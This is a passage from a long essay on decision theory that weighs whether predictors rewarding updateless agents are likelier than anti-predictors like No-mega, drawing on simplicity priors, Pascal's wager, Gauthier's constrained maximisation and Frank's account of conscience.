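Nesov's first objection shows that UDT becomes very hard to use if we admit every No-mega, but not that a realistic prior leaves them out. His second is better, but it also applies to Omega. Before the agent has heard of either being, Omega is just one more strange predictor, and her incentive should cancel out along with everyone else's. Nesov saw this, and said that the real difficulty was how to get Omega into the calculation. His solution was a hypothetical state of knowledge in which the agent knows the rules of the game but not the result of the coin toss. He conceded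 that his only reason for forgetting the result while remembering the rules was that it gives a problem one can solve.

| What the agent takes as known | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| She has met Omega, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |
| She has met Omega, but the coin is still in the air | $4,950 | $0 |
| She has met no one, and Omega and No-mega are equally likely | $2,475 | $5,000 |

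The case for paying is clear only in the middle row, and the agent in *Counterfactual Mugging* was never in that position. One philosopher who favours one-boxing, and has some sympathy for choosing by policy, admits that he doesn't know how to pick the right position from which to judge policies. An earlier stage of one's own life won't do, since people have believed foolish things as children, and if we go back to before birth, it's unclear what an unborn soul would know. He adds that even if we found the right position, we might have no idea which policy looks best from it.

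In 2010, contributors to LessWrong discussed whether Omega could settle the matter by proving that No-mega doesn't exist. One of them imagined a scene in which Omega proves that there is no anti-mugger and then asks the agent for the money. In a second scene, an anti-mugger proves that there is no Omega and then pays the agent according to what she would have done in the first. If Omega's proof persuades her to pay, she loses in the second scene. Another contributor replied that Omega would have to prove that the anti-mugger had very little weight in any of the possible worlds she cares about, not just that he was absent from this one. The first contributor called this a very tall order, and reported that Nesov, when pressed, had admitted to not knowing what he would do if Omega turned up in real life.

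### Does every predictor have an equally likely opposite?

The same thread contains a clever attempt to show that the agent should pay even if No-megas are common. Take any being that does X if it predicts that the agent would pay Omega, and Y if it predicts that she would refuse. We can describe an opposite being that does Y in the first case and X in the second. If the two are equally likely, the agent's expected gain from one by being disposed to pay equals her expected loss from the other, so the pair doesn't affect her decision. No-mega's opposite is Yes-mega, who gives money to people who would pay Omega.

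Omega explains her rules truthfully before asking for anything. An opposite being who gave the same explanation and did the reverse would be a liar, whereas Omega is trustworthy in the story. The commenter who proposed the argument therefore concluded that Omega's opposite is much less probable than Omega. All the other beings cancel in pairs, so Omega's offer is left over and the agent should pay.

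We can see what this would achieve by giving Omega, No-mega and Yes-mega prior probabilities w, n and y. If Yes-mega pays $10,000, as No-mega does, then paying is the better disposition when

4,950w + 10,000y > 10,000n.

If y equals n, this is true however common No-mega is, even if it is a thousand times likelier than Omega. The agent can then ignore the 2.02 to 1 requirement.

But the cancellation has to be almost exact. The inequality fails as soon as n exceeds y by 0.495w, and w is presumably tiny. Suppose Omega has a probability of one in a trillion, and the beings who would reward paying her and those who would reward refusing each have a total probability of about one in a million. Refusing is then better if the second group is more probable than the first by just one part in two million. If those beings offer prizes a million times larger, an imbalance a million times smaller is enough.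 The commenter admitted to feeling "a little uneasy" about having no proof that such tiny probabilities don't dominate once the symmetry breaks, especially when the stakes are high.

A critic in the thread argued that if the agent can tell honest beings from dishonest ones and shift her probabilities to match, other pairs of opposites should also become unequally probable, because some liars have honest opposites. The commenter replied that the story stipulates only that Omega is honest. If it stipulated that every being is honest, we could define a being's opposite as reversing both its behaviour and its explanation. Omega's opposite would then say truthfully that it rewards people who would refuse to pay *it*. The critic objected that this new being no longer cares whether the agent would pay the original Omega, which was why opposites were introduced, and doubted that the commenter had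 proved anything. They agreed on nothing further in the thread.

I think the critic was right that the definition changed along the way, but part of the argument survives. An honest being that judges the agent by how she deals with *it* has a harmless honest opposite, because she can listen to the rules and respond to each being differently. The honest opposite of Newcomb's predictor is the plain reversal, which rewards two-boxing, and everyone two-boxes. The demon in the Revenge judges her by how she deals with someone else, so she can't protect herself by listening to its rules. Its opposite would offer the same two boxes and put the million in for people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem. If the demon and this opposite are equally likely, the Revenge is no longer a reason to be a two-boxer, however common demons are.

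The commenter gave no reason why opposites should be equally likely, just as geropy gave none for Newcomb's problem and its inverse. The two assumptions also lead to different results. If we consider only Newcomb's predictor and the demon, and give them equal weight, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. If we add the demon's generous opposite, also with equal weight, one-boxers are $999,000 ahead. The only thing that changed between the two calculations is the number of predictors we thought of. So if we are equally ignorant about every predictor, we can't tell which disposition earns more.

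The argument that Omega's lying opposite is improbable also has a gap. The story can stipulate that the Omega who appears is honest, but a UDT agent still needs to know how much weight her prior gives to liars who would look and sound exactly like the honest Omega. If a liar would secretly pay refusers $10,000 on heads and take nothing from anyone, honest Omegas must be at least about 1.01 times as likely as liars for paying to be worthwhile. They may well be, for instance because an honest predictor can build up a record that people can check. But the symmetry argument needs such a reason and doesn't supply it.

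### Lizard worlds

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) treats the trouble as a general one about learning. It imagines a UDT agent whose prior gave a 50% chance to being born on a planet of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards admire agents who update, and they richly reward anyone whose whole policy fits that ideal. The agent can see that she is on Earth, but when she meets Omega she still refuses to pay, because the lizards' reward is worth more by her prior than Omega's.

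A 50% chance of lizards is absurd, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn what her world is like, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. Demski wrote that a UDT agent with such a prior would probably never learn, because imaginary lizards would continue to determine her choices. A reader replied that this would happen only if the worlds that reward a given act outweighed the worlds that penalise it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the point, but he still didn't think everything would cancel out. He expected many situations in which other possible worlds influenced the agent more than her knowledge of her own.

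Another reader asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that agents who update have tools for dealing with such a god, but that those tools don't work on the lizards. An agent who updates can stop caring what the lizards want once she learns that she isn't on their planet, while a UDT agent who learns the same thing keeps caring.

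Demski explores a compromise in which the agent judges her policies from a prior that gradually catches up with her evidence. At first she is nearly updateless, but over time she takes in more of what she has observed, always with a delay. She would eventually stop caring about No-mega, and also about the branch in which the coin landed heads. If Omega came back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss, she would eventually refuse. Demski doesn't firmly endorse the rule. The dilemma about updating is so hard to escape because an agent who stops caring about No-mega, on the grounds that he never appeared, will tend to stop caring about heads for the same reason.

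To avoid this, a rule would have to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Demski suggests that an agent should perhaps update when she is unsure which beliefs she endorses, and remain updateless about matters like coin tosses. She might then update on whether the world contains more Omegas or No-megas, but not on the toss. One of his readers objected that we can't know in advance which updates are safe, because someone might punish us for exactly the updates the rule permits. Demski was willing to assume that nobody does, provided that the theory also behaves fairly sensibly if somebody does. But that assumption again depends on how common anti-predictors are.

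### What good odds would leave open

Suppose we established that rewarding predictors are a hundred times as common as anti-predictors and offer similar prizes. A follower of CDT could accept this and still take both boxes because she thinks, as Joyce does, that the odds affect which disposition to acquire but not which act is rational. The philosopher who was unsure where to judge policies from illustrates her position with a powerful being who pays millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio. It might be worth acquiring that belief, but it would still be false.

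He suspects that much of the remaining dispute is about the word "rational", since both sides agree on which disposition to have and on what it earns. They still disagree about predictions already made. Suppose a predictor examined the agent yesterday and will offer her the boxes tomorrow. A CDT agent sees no benefit in becoming a one-boxer today, because nothing she does now can affect what is in the box. Good odds of meeting rewarding predictors give her a reason to change only if some predictors have yet to examine her. A UDT agent with the same odds one-boxes tomorrow even though the predictor has already examined her.

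## Is an anti-predictor a more complicated hypothesis?

In winwonce's thread, interstice turned to a version of Occam's razor. If simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, and Omega is simpler than No-mega, an agent should think Omega more likely before she has met anyone. winwonce thought this kind of argument might work but would be hard to make rigorous.

### Simplicity in bits

The **description length** of a hypothesis, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program, written in 0s and 1s, that makes a chosen computer produce a complete description of the hypothesis. A **simplicity prior** gives the hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. The best-known prior of this sort is Ray Solomonoff's. We can picture it as feeding the computer coin tosses in place of a program, since the chance that the first K tosses spell out a given K-bit program is 2^−K.

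To compare two hypotheses, we need only the difference between their lengths. If an anti-predictor takes d more bits to describe than a rewarding predictor, the rewarding predictor is 2^d times as likely. If d is 10, she is about 1,000 times as likely, and if d is 20, she is about a million times as likely.

Nobody has calculated K for Omega or any similar predictor. That would require writing a program that describes a world containing her and proving that no shorter program describes the same world, and no general method exists for such proofs. All the figures in this debate are therefore guesses. But Omega and No-mega are alike in most respects, so we may be able to estimate the difference in K between them without knowing K for either.

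### Does No-mega's description include Omega's?

interstice supposed that Omega and No-mega each take 1,000 bits to describe, which gives each of them a weight of 2^−1000. So far they look equally likely. But No-mega could take an interest in what the agent would do in any world at all. To get the No-mega of winwonce's story, we have to add that he has picked the world containing Omega, and describing that world takes another 1,000 bits. A No-mega who rewards people for refusing Omega therefore takes 2,000 bits. Omega is 2^1000 times as likely as he is, a number with 302 digits, and the break-even odds are only 2.02 to 1. On these figures the agent should clearly pay.

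winwonce objected that No-mega doesn't have to simulate the agent's meeting with Omega to know how it would go, just as we can often tell what a program will output without running it. interstice answered that the method of prediction doesn't matter. However No-mega arrives at his prediction, it is about her dealings with Omega, so a description of him has to bring Omega in. interstice then fell back on a weaker claim, that No-mega takes some number of extra bits, say 100. That would still make Omega about 10^30 times as likely.

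winwonce also thought that interstice's argument would tell the agent *not* to pay, because it would let her dismiss the heads branch once she had seen tails. But heads and tails have equally long descriptions, so heads keeps half of Omega's weight and the agent still has a reason to pay. No-mega's world has very little weight from the start, whatever the agent goes on to see. This is a real advantage of the argument. It treats No-mega and the coin differently without asking the agent to update on one and not on the other.

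But the figure of 1,000 extra bits is much too high. Omega and No-mega are both honest, have money to give away and can predict the same person, and a program can describe these shared traits once and then refer back to them. We could turn Omega's description into No-mega's by replacing the offer with a clause such as "pays her if she would refuse the being just described". Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, so that clause would add around 50 bits, which is closer to interstice's estimate of 100 than to 1,000.

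It's also possible that No-mega is no more complex than Omega. A thing can take longer to describe than a larger thing that contains it. A short program can print every possible book of a given length, but printing almost any one of them alone would take a very long program. Anyone with No-mega's description could turn it into Omega's by adding a short instruction to make the imagined being real, so Omega's description is at most slightly longer than No-mega's. interstice's claim that No-mega is "strictly more complex" assumes that there is no shorter way to describe No-mega than to describe Omega and add to it.

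An anti-predictor might follow a general rule that doesn't mention Omega. For example, a being might pay everyone who never gives something for nothing, and so reward people who refuse Omega. Demski's lizards, who admire agents that update, are another example. Such beings could be as simple to describe as Omega, or simpler. The extra-bits argument works against an anti-predictor designed to frustrate one particular predictor, but it has little force against one that rewards a general trait that happens to include refusing Omega.

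### What each kind of reversal costs

We can turn a program for Newcomb's predictor into a program for her plain reversal by swapping two payoffs. This adds a few bits at most and perhaps none, since neither order of the payoffs has to make the program longer. So simplicity gives us hardly any reason to expect Newcomb's predictor more than her plain reversal. This isn't a problem for one-boxers, because the plain reversal doesn't harm them.

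Newcomb's Revenge needs a longer description than Newcomb's problem. In the Revenge, the demon fills the box if the agent would take both boxes *in a game where a predictor fills the box if the agent would take one*. The italicized words describe a second game, which Newcomb's problem doesn't need. Since the two games use the same boxes and sums, the second description can reuse most of the first, but it still has to state the difference. The Revenge is therefore probably a little more far-fetched than the original by the standard of description length, contrary to Schwarz's impression.

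A critic can make the gap smaller by simplifying the demon. The boxes in the Revenge hardly matter, since everyone takes both. The demon could drop them and send a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, as No-mega does with people who would refuse Omega. His description would then contain only one game. He would still have to imagine that game, whereas Newcomb's predictor sets it up, and he would have to pay for the opposite choice. It's hard to see how describing these differences could take no extra bits, but it might take only a handful.

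The demon's generous opposite, who pays people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem, differs from him by another swap of payoffs, so their descriptions are nearly equal in length. This gives some support to the commenter who wanted to cancel each being against its opposite but had no reason for treating them as equally likely. The support is too weak, because the two beings would have to be almost exactly equally likely, and a difference of a single bit makes one twice as likely as the other. The commenter can make a stronger argument from simplicity about liars. An honest Omega explains her rule and then follows it, so her description has to state the rule only once. A liar's description has to state the rule and then say how his conduct departs from it. Honest Omegas had to be only about 1.01 times as likely as the liars who would secretly pay refusers, and a single extra bit in the liars'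 description would make honest Omegas twice as likely.

A theory-targeting environment must specify a decision theory. Spelling the theory out, including how the agent forms beliefs and works out what depends on her choice, could take thousands of bits. But if the world already contains a copy of the theory, the description can point to that copy, and picking one program out of a million takes only about 20 bits. An environment that punishes "whatever procedure this agent is running" may take fewer still, since the agent is already part of the description. So the environments that would be worst for an agent have some of the shortest descriptions, given a world that contains her. The same is true of environments that reward whatever procedure she is running, and it holds whether she follows CDT or FDT.

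### How many bits are enough?

We can turn break-even odds into a number of bits by taking their logarithm to base 2.

| Pair of predictors | Break-even odds | Extra bits the anti-predictor must take |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Revenge, no errors | 1.001 | 0.0014 |
| The same, each right 50.1% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| Omega and No-mega | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| No errors, Revenge prize of $10 million | 10.01 | 3.3 |
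| No errors, Revenge prize of $1 billion | 1,001 | 10 |

If the Revenge takes even one more bit to describe than Newcomb's problem, Newcomb's predictor is twice as likely as the demon, and one-boxing is comfortably the better disposition. In the counterfactual mugging, one extra bit falls just short, because it makes Omega only 2 times as likely as No-mega and the required ratio is 2.02. Two extra bits would be more than enough. So interstice needed far fewer than 100 bits, and the argument holds even against the simplified demon, provided that the prizes are equal and that we can trust a difference of a bit or two.

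We probably can't say that an anti-predictor is a more complicated hypothesis, because description length depends on which computer we choose. Suppose one computer has a built-in instruction for asking what an agent would do in some other game, and another has to build that instruction out of simpler ones. An anti-predictor will have a shorter description on the first computer than on the second. We could even design a computer on which the demon in the Revenge takes a single bit to describe and Newcomb's predictor takes a page.

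The choice of computer can change description lengths only so much. Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for any other if we first give it a translator. The shortest description of any hypothesis on one computer is therefore longer than its shortest description on another by at most the length of that translator. This makes description length a respectable measure for long strings of data, where a few hundred bits hardly matter. But an advantage of 2 bits, or 100, could disappear when we change computers. In practice, the description lengths of two beings who share most of their parts should change by similar amounts, and it would take a rather contrived machine to shift one relative to the other by more than a few bits, though this still leaves the smallest advantages in doubt.

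The choice of computer also matters more for UDT agents than for agents that update. A bad choice can favor a wrong hypothesis by a few hundred bits. If an agent updates, evidence soon outweighs that advantage, but UDT agents never update, so for them it is permanent. As a commenter in winwonce's thread noted, the results that make Solomonoff's prior attractive for learning are therefore much less helpful to UDT agents.

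### Bigger prizes

Each time an anti-predictor doubles his prize, he makes up for one bit of extra complexity. An anti-predictor who is 10 bits more complicated than Newcomb's predictor is about a thousandth as likely, and he makes up for this if he offers a billion dollars and the predictor offers a million. If he is 50 bits more complicated, he needs to offer about 10^21 dollars.

But enormous numbers can have very short descriptions. Changing 10^6 to 10^1000 takes only a dozen or so bits, because only the exponent changes. Yet a prize of 10^1000 dollars is large enough to offset about 3,300 bits of added complexity. (Nobody could spend that much money, but the prize could be anything the agent wants without limit, such as more years of good life.) Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a mugger who keeps raising the reward he promises until it outweighs his victim's disbelief.

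A defender of the extra-bits argument can reply that rewarding predictors may offer huge prizes too. For any given prize, a version of Newcomb's predictor who offers it takes fewer bits to describe than a demon who offers the same amount, so comparing them one prize at a time always favors one-boxing.

But we could also compare each predictor with a demon who offers a much bigger prize, and then two-boxing comes out ahead every time. Both sets of comparisons eventually include every predictor and every demon. Because the prizes grow faster than the weights shrink, the expected gains have no definite total, and the answer depends on the order in which we add them. The agent can avoid this only if there is a limit to how much she can gain. If the best possible outcome is a million times as good for her as winning Newcomb's million, an advantage of 20 bits is about enough to outweigh any single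 demon.

### The god who rewards disbelief

In Pascal's wager, the prize is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that Blaise Pascal offered prudential reasons for believing in God rather than a proof that God exists. He argued that belief is the best bet. If God exists, believers gain an infinitely happy life, and if he doesn't, they have staked only something finite. Any chance of an infinite gain, however small, is worth more than a finite stake, so we should believe.

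Diderot and Voltaire objected to Pascal's wager in the eighteenth century on the grounds that there is more than one god to bet on. Philosophers have since invented gods who reward only people who prefer Chardonnay, or who step on every third crack in the sidewalk. The god who most resembles an anti-predictor is the "Perverse Master" in an essay by Michael Martin, published online by Internet Infidels. He gives infinite bliss to people who believe in no supernatural beings and torments forever anyone who believes in one, including him. Knowing his rules doesn't protect people who believe he exists, because that belief breaks them. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that the many-gods objection is decisive.

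In *You Bet Your Life* (1989), William Lycan and George Schlesinger gave a reply much like interstice's. They compare choosing between gods to choosing between scientific theories. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists prefer the simplest. They think the simplest god is an absolutely perfect being, because that one property settles all the others, whereas a god who favors Chardonnay drinkers needs an extra stipulation.

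Bradley Armour-Garb, in *Betting on God* (1999), argues that this reply fails, although he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. Saka, in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects both Schlesinger's appeal to simplicity and Jeff Jordan's proposal to consider only traditional religions.

Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, in *Betting against Pascal's Wager* (1994), find only one of the traditional objections convincing, namely that Pascal assumes a particular theology without justifying it. They also suggest a possibility without a god, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Lycan and Schlesinger can't answer this by pointing to the simplest god. A defender of the wager could reply that laws that detect people's religious opinions would be complicated, which seems right, but laws that rewarded belief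 would be complicated for the same reason.

Mougin and Sober's example also shows a gap in the simplicity reply. Even if a perfect being is the simplest god, we still don't know whether it would reward belief held as a bet or prefer honest doubt. Newcomb's predictor has the same gap. "A being who can predict any choice" may be a very short description, but it fits her and her plain reversal equally well, because it doesn't specify the payoffs.

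*Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (Jackson and Rogers, 2019) is a more recent defence of the wager that doesn't rely on simplicity. Jackson and Rogers first point out that some infinite prizes are better than others. Suppose two heavens are equally pleasant and last forever, but you have a 0.999999 chance of reaching one and a 0.000001 chance of reaching the other. Standard decision theory gives both an infinite expected value, yet anyone would choose the first. They propose to multiply each worldview's probability by the happiness or suffering it promises per year, add up the results over longer and longer periods, and find the ratio that the totals approach.

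They illustrate this with a man called Peter, who divides his confidence among eight simplified worldviews. He gives atheism 50%, and Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism 3% each. Over a single century, atheism is his best bet. In the long run, it ties for last place, because nothing he gains or loses if atheism is true lasts longer than a century, and Islam comes first. Peter thinks Islam is no more likely than Hinduism or Mormonism, but in the example its hell is twice as bad as theirs, so he gains more by avoiding it.

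Jackson and Rogers apply the same method to Mougin and Sober's afterlife for atheists. That hypothesis favors atheism only for people who find it likely enough, and Jackson and Rogers expect most people to have more confidence in some other view that promises an infinite reward. They don't explain why people *should* have more confidence in it. They answer the objection that we can invent infinitely many gods by saying that every decision involves infinitely many possible states of the world, and we always leave most of them out. Nesov made a similar point about No-megas. Like Nesov, they don't say which possibilities to leave out.

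Their method has a safeguard that a simplicity prior alone lacks. They assume that nobody can experience more than a finite amount of happiness at any one moment. Without such a limit, there could be a "super-worldview" with so much pleasure on offer that it would be the best bet even for someone who gave it an extremely low probability. This is the same problem as the demon with the enormous prize, and they solve it in the same way, by limiting how much anyone can gain.

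Newcomb's problem differs from Pascal's wager in ways that mostly help one-boxers. If the prizes are infinite, halving a god's probability leaves the expected value of worshipping him infinite, so a simpler god has no advantage unless we add a rule for ranking infinite prizes. Lycan and Schlesinger need the rule that one should choose the most probable god. Newcomb's predictor offers a finite sum, so each bit by which her description is shorter than the demon's doubles what the agent can expect from her relative to the demon.

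The other important difference is that no one has observed which believers and unbelievers are rewarded after death, whereas Newcomb's predictor has a record. People have taken one box or two, and others can count how often the opaque box was full. If demons like the one in the Revenge existed, people could in principle notice that too, by comparing how one-boxers and two-boxers fare when they are offered the other game. An agent who is willing to learn from such records when she chooses her disposition doesn't have to rely on description length alone.

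### Simple laws and complicated predictors

interstice's calculation has a further problem that no choice of computer or limit on prizes will fix. It treats Omega and No-mega as if each had to be written into the world directly. But a simplicity prior gives weight to whole worlds, and a world with short laws can be full of things that would take a very long time to describe one by one. A human genome takes about six billion bits to write out in the obvious way. If we had to specify a person from nothing, the simplicity prior would make people almost inconceivably improbable, even if the genome could be compressed a great deal. There are about eight billion of them, because fairly simple laws produced them. A solid gold cube a mile wide has a very short description, and nobody has ever come across one.

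Predictors who arise in this way can easily outweigh the ones interstice considered. interstice gave a probability of 999 in 1,000 to a "normal world", in which the agent's decision about Omega makes no difference, and 2^−1000 to a world with Omega in it. Suppose instead that an agent in the normal world has a one in a billion chance of meeting someone who judges her by how she would treat a being like Omega. That chance is about 10^292 times the probability interstice gave to Omega's world. Whether the agent should be disposed to pay then depends almost entirely on what such people tend to reward, and hardly at all on the length of Omega's description.

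The extra bits may also make an anti-predictor only slightly less probable in a world like ours. Describing Newcomb's problem from scratch takes many bits, but philosophers have been discussing it since 1969, and anyone who knows it can think of the Revenge by adding a sentence. A rich eccentric who wanted to stage one of the two games could stage the other with hardly any more trouble. But people rarely come across either game, and when someone does try to predict them, it is usually a lender, an employer or a driver on a desert road, who has a stake in being right.

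## Do trade and natural selection favour rewarding predictors?

The driver in the Parfit's hitchhiker problem makes more money if she can judge who will pay her. In Yudkowsky's version, she makes $80 on each passenger who later pays the promised $100, and loses $20 on each one who doesn't. Suppose she passes 100 stranded people, half of whom would pay. She makes $3,000 if she rescues them all, and $4,000 if she can tell who would pay and rescues only them. If she instead rescues only the people who she correctly predicts won't pay, she loses $1,000. Good judgement matters even more where honesty is rare. If only one person in ten would pay, rescuing everyone loses $1,000 and rescuing only the ten who would pay makes $800.

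Lenders and employers are in the same position as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because they gain by trusting trustworthy people and usually lose by trusting anyone else. They have a motive to become rewarding predictors, and anyone who becomes a punishing predictor will tend to run out of money. This argument from motive doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to describe either kind of predictor.

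The reader who told Schwarz in 2023 that revengeful demons are rare relied on this argument. The reader wrote that dealings based on trust can have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, because the trusted person gets the large reward of being trusted and passes up the smaller reward of abusing that trust. The reader cited a 2014 essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, in support.

### What other people can see

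Soares argued that Newcomblike problems are the norm in human life. On his account, we face one whenever other people learn something about how we will decide, through a channel we don't control, and act on what they learn. People form first impressions almost instantly, notice expressions we can't suppress, and usually get to know a potential flatmate or business partner before choosing them. CDT can do badly even when their judgements are quite unreliable.

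His simplest example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy doesn't get it, and if she acts boldly the interviewers laugh at her, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates who know they will act boldly come across as confident, and those who know they will act timidly come across as shy. Once the interview has begun, a CDT agent reasons that timidity can't hurt her and might save her $10. But she knows beforehand that she will reason this way, so she comes across as shy and gets nothing.

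One reader objected that the interview isn't like Newcomb's problem just because the impression a candidate makes is correlated with what she does. Decision theorists often discuss an imaginary gene that causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. Smokers would then get cancer more often, but giving up smoking wouldn't protect anyone. Soares accepted the reader's correction that the interview is like Newcomb's problem only if a different plan would have given the candidate a different demeanour.

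Another commenter suggested that a candidate's demeanour might depend on how much she minds being laughed at. Candidates who don't mind seem confident and may as well be bold, but one who does mind seems shy and just loses $10 if she resolves to be bold. The commenter made the same point about trust, arguing that our values separately affect what we say and what we do. Someone who judges us by what we say is learning about our values, so her opinion wouldn't change if we decided differently on one occasion.

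I think many human judges go by a person's traits without modelling how that person will reason. A driver on a desert road, for example, may decide whether to pick up a hitchhiker by whether he sounds grateful. If so, the hitchhiker can't improve his chances just by deciding to pay, and FDT gives him no more reason to pay than CDT does. But the driver will lose money if she goes by a trait that has nothing to do with paying, so she has an incentive to look for traits that honest people have and cheats lack, and those traits are still worth having.

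It may also be hard to have the traits without the conduct. Soares knew two people who couldn't keep a job and blamed bad luck. Neither could seem reliable while behaving unreliably, and he thought both would be better off if they became trustworthy. The comment about values conceded that keeping up an act is exhausting, and that the best way to imitate someone with different values may be to simulate having them, which can lead to really having them. It concluded that a selfish CDT agent who could rewrite herself would do better to change her values than her decision theory.

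### How good do the judges have to be?

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was responding to the Fool in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who willingly makes agreements but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. Hobbes thought people needed a powerful sovereign to hold them to their word (Uzan-Milofsky 2006, *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*), but Gauthier thought reason could do it.

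He considered the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A **straightforward maximiser** does whatever is best for her given what she expects others to do, so she defects. A **constrained maximiser** cooperates with people she believes are also constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

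A defender of the Fool can argue that some proportion of other people will cooperate and that, whatever the proportion, you do better by exploiting them. This treats other people's conduct as fixed, much as a two-boxer treats the contents of the opaque box. Gauthier replied that constrained maximisers won't cooperate with someone they recognise as a cheat. If everyone's disposition were visible, cheats would never find a victim, and constrained maximisers would do better than cheats wherever there were other constrained maximisers to cooperate with.

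Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier also considered "translucent" people, whose dispositions others can judge imperfectly but better than by guessing. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili 2021) sets out the calculation from a 1990 reprint of Gauthier's argument. Exploiting someone yields 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual defection u′, and being exploited 0. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability q that she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser and he recognises her as one, which lets him exploit her.

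Everyone can expect at least u′ from mutual defection, apart from these two kinds of encounter. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ when she cooperates with another and loses u′ when someone exploits her, so she expects

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ when he exploits someone, so he expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

If we subtract u′ from both and divide by rq(u″ − u′), we find that she does better than he does when

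p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / (r(u″ − u′)).

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating. It is always more than 1, so p must exceed q even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser. The second term grows without limit as constrained maximisers become rarer.

Suppose that mutual defection gives each player 1/3 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p/q must be more than 3.

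This becomes a requirement on how well people judge character if we assume that everyone judges everyone else correctly with the same probability, a, and that any two people's judgements of each other are independent. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability a², and a cheat succeeds with probability a(1 − a), so p/q is a/(1 − a).

| Constrained maximisers in the population | p/q must exceed | Accuracy needed |
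|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |

If half the population are constrained maximisers and predictions are 80% accurate, a constrained maximiser expects a payoff of about 0.41 and a straightforward maximiser about 0.39. At 70% accuracy, the straightforward maximiser does better, with about 0.40 to the constrained maximiser's 0.38. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, one-boxers do better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The thresholds differ because a one-boxer gives up only a small prize for the chance of a very large one, while a cooperator risks a good deal for a moderate gain. So we can't infer from Newcomb's problem that very slight predictability is enough to make trustworthiness advantageous.

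Gauthier's calculation leaves out cases where one constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and exploits her by accident. On the figures above, counting these cases helps the constrained maximisers. One of the pair gets 1 and the other gets 0, an average of 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 each would get from mutual defection. When constrained maximisers make up half the population, the accuracy they need falls from 75% to 67%.

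Other assumptions are harder to repair. In an earlier statement of the argument, Gauthier took the fact that constraint gives people some chance of cooperating as enough to show that it pays. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) objects that the chance must be high enough to make up for occasional exploitation. It adds that people must know how good everyone else's judgement is, know that others know this, and so on. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one person choosing a disposition on entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses at once, nobody can take r as given, because r depends on what they choose.

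### Conscience as a signal

If people are to judge each other correctly three times out of four, honest people must give some sign of their honesty that cheats can't easily copy. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank suggests how emotions could provide one. A blush may expose and embarrass a liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage when a situation calls for trust. In Frank's model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes solve problems of this kind, where people need to bind themselves to do something they won't want to do when the time comes. The tastes that emerge are very unlike those that economists usually assume.

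On this account, a conscience has two effects. It makes cheating unpleasant, so its owner cheats less, and if it shows in her face, other people can tell that she will cheat less. Only the second effect benefits her. If nobody can detect a hitchhiker's conscience, drivers either leave her to die in the desert, as they would a cheat, or stop for everyone, in which case she pays $100 that a cheat would keep.

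Natural selection could favour such a conscience, but it could also favour people who fake one. In Gauthier's terms, good fakers increase q. As fakers become more common, the ability to detect them becomes more useful, so selection may improve both faking and detection. This does not guarantee that people will judge each other accurately. Gauthier knew that his argument relies on people's ability to judge each other, and held that the real irrationality is failing to develop that ability.

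Selection also depends on where the population starts. Suppose p/q is 5, the payoffs are those above, and whichever type earns more becomes more common. Constrained maximisers then spread if they already make up more than a quarter of the population, and die out if they make up less. So natural selection can preserve widespread trust without being able to create it among strangers who are nearly all cheats. A few cooperators might get started if they mostly met one another, as relatives or neighbours do, but that goes beyond Gauthier's model, in which people meet at random. (Simulated competitions can test what happens when they don't.)

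### Would an agent who follows CDT do just as well?

All this suggests that people who judge character are mostly rewarding predictors, but it doesn't yet follow that they make followers of CDT poorer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that situations like the prisoner's dilemma may have come up a lot in human evolution. He denies that evolution must therefore have favoured agents who choose as FDT prescribes, since agents can also cooperate because of what they want. If he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he writes, "I would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others."

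His example is a prisoner called Twinky, whom the police have arrested along with her clone. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she should add the two together. Her silence brings the total to two years instead of ten if the clone stays silent, and the total is ten either way if the clone confesses. Silence is never worse and may be better, so a caring CDT agent stays silent.

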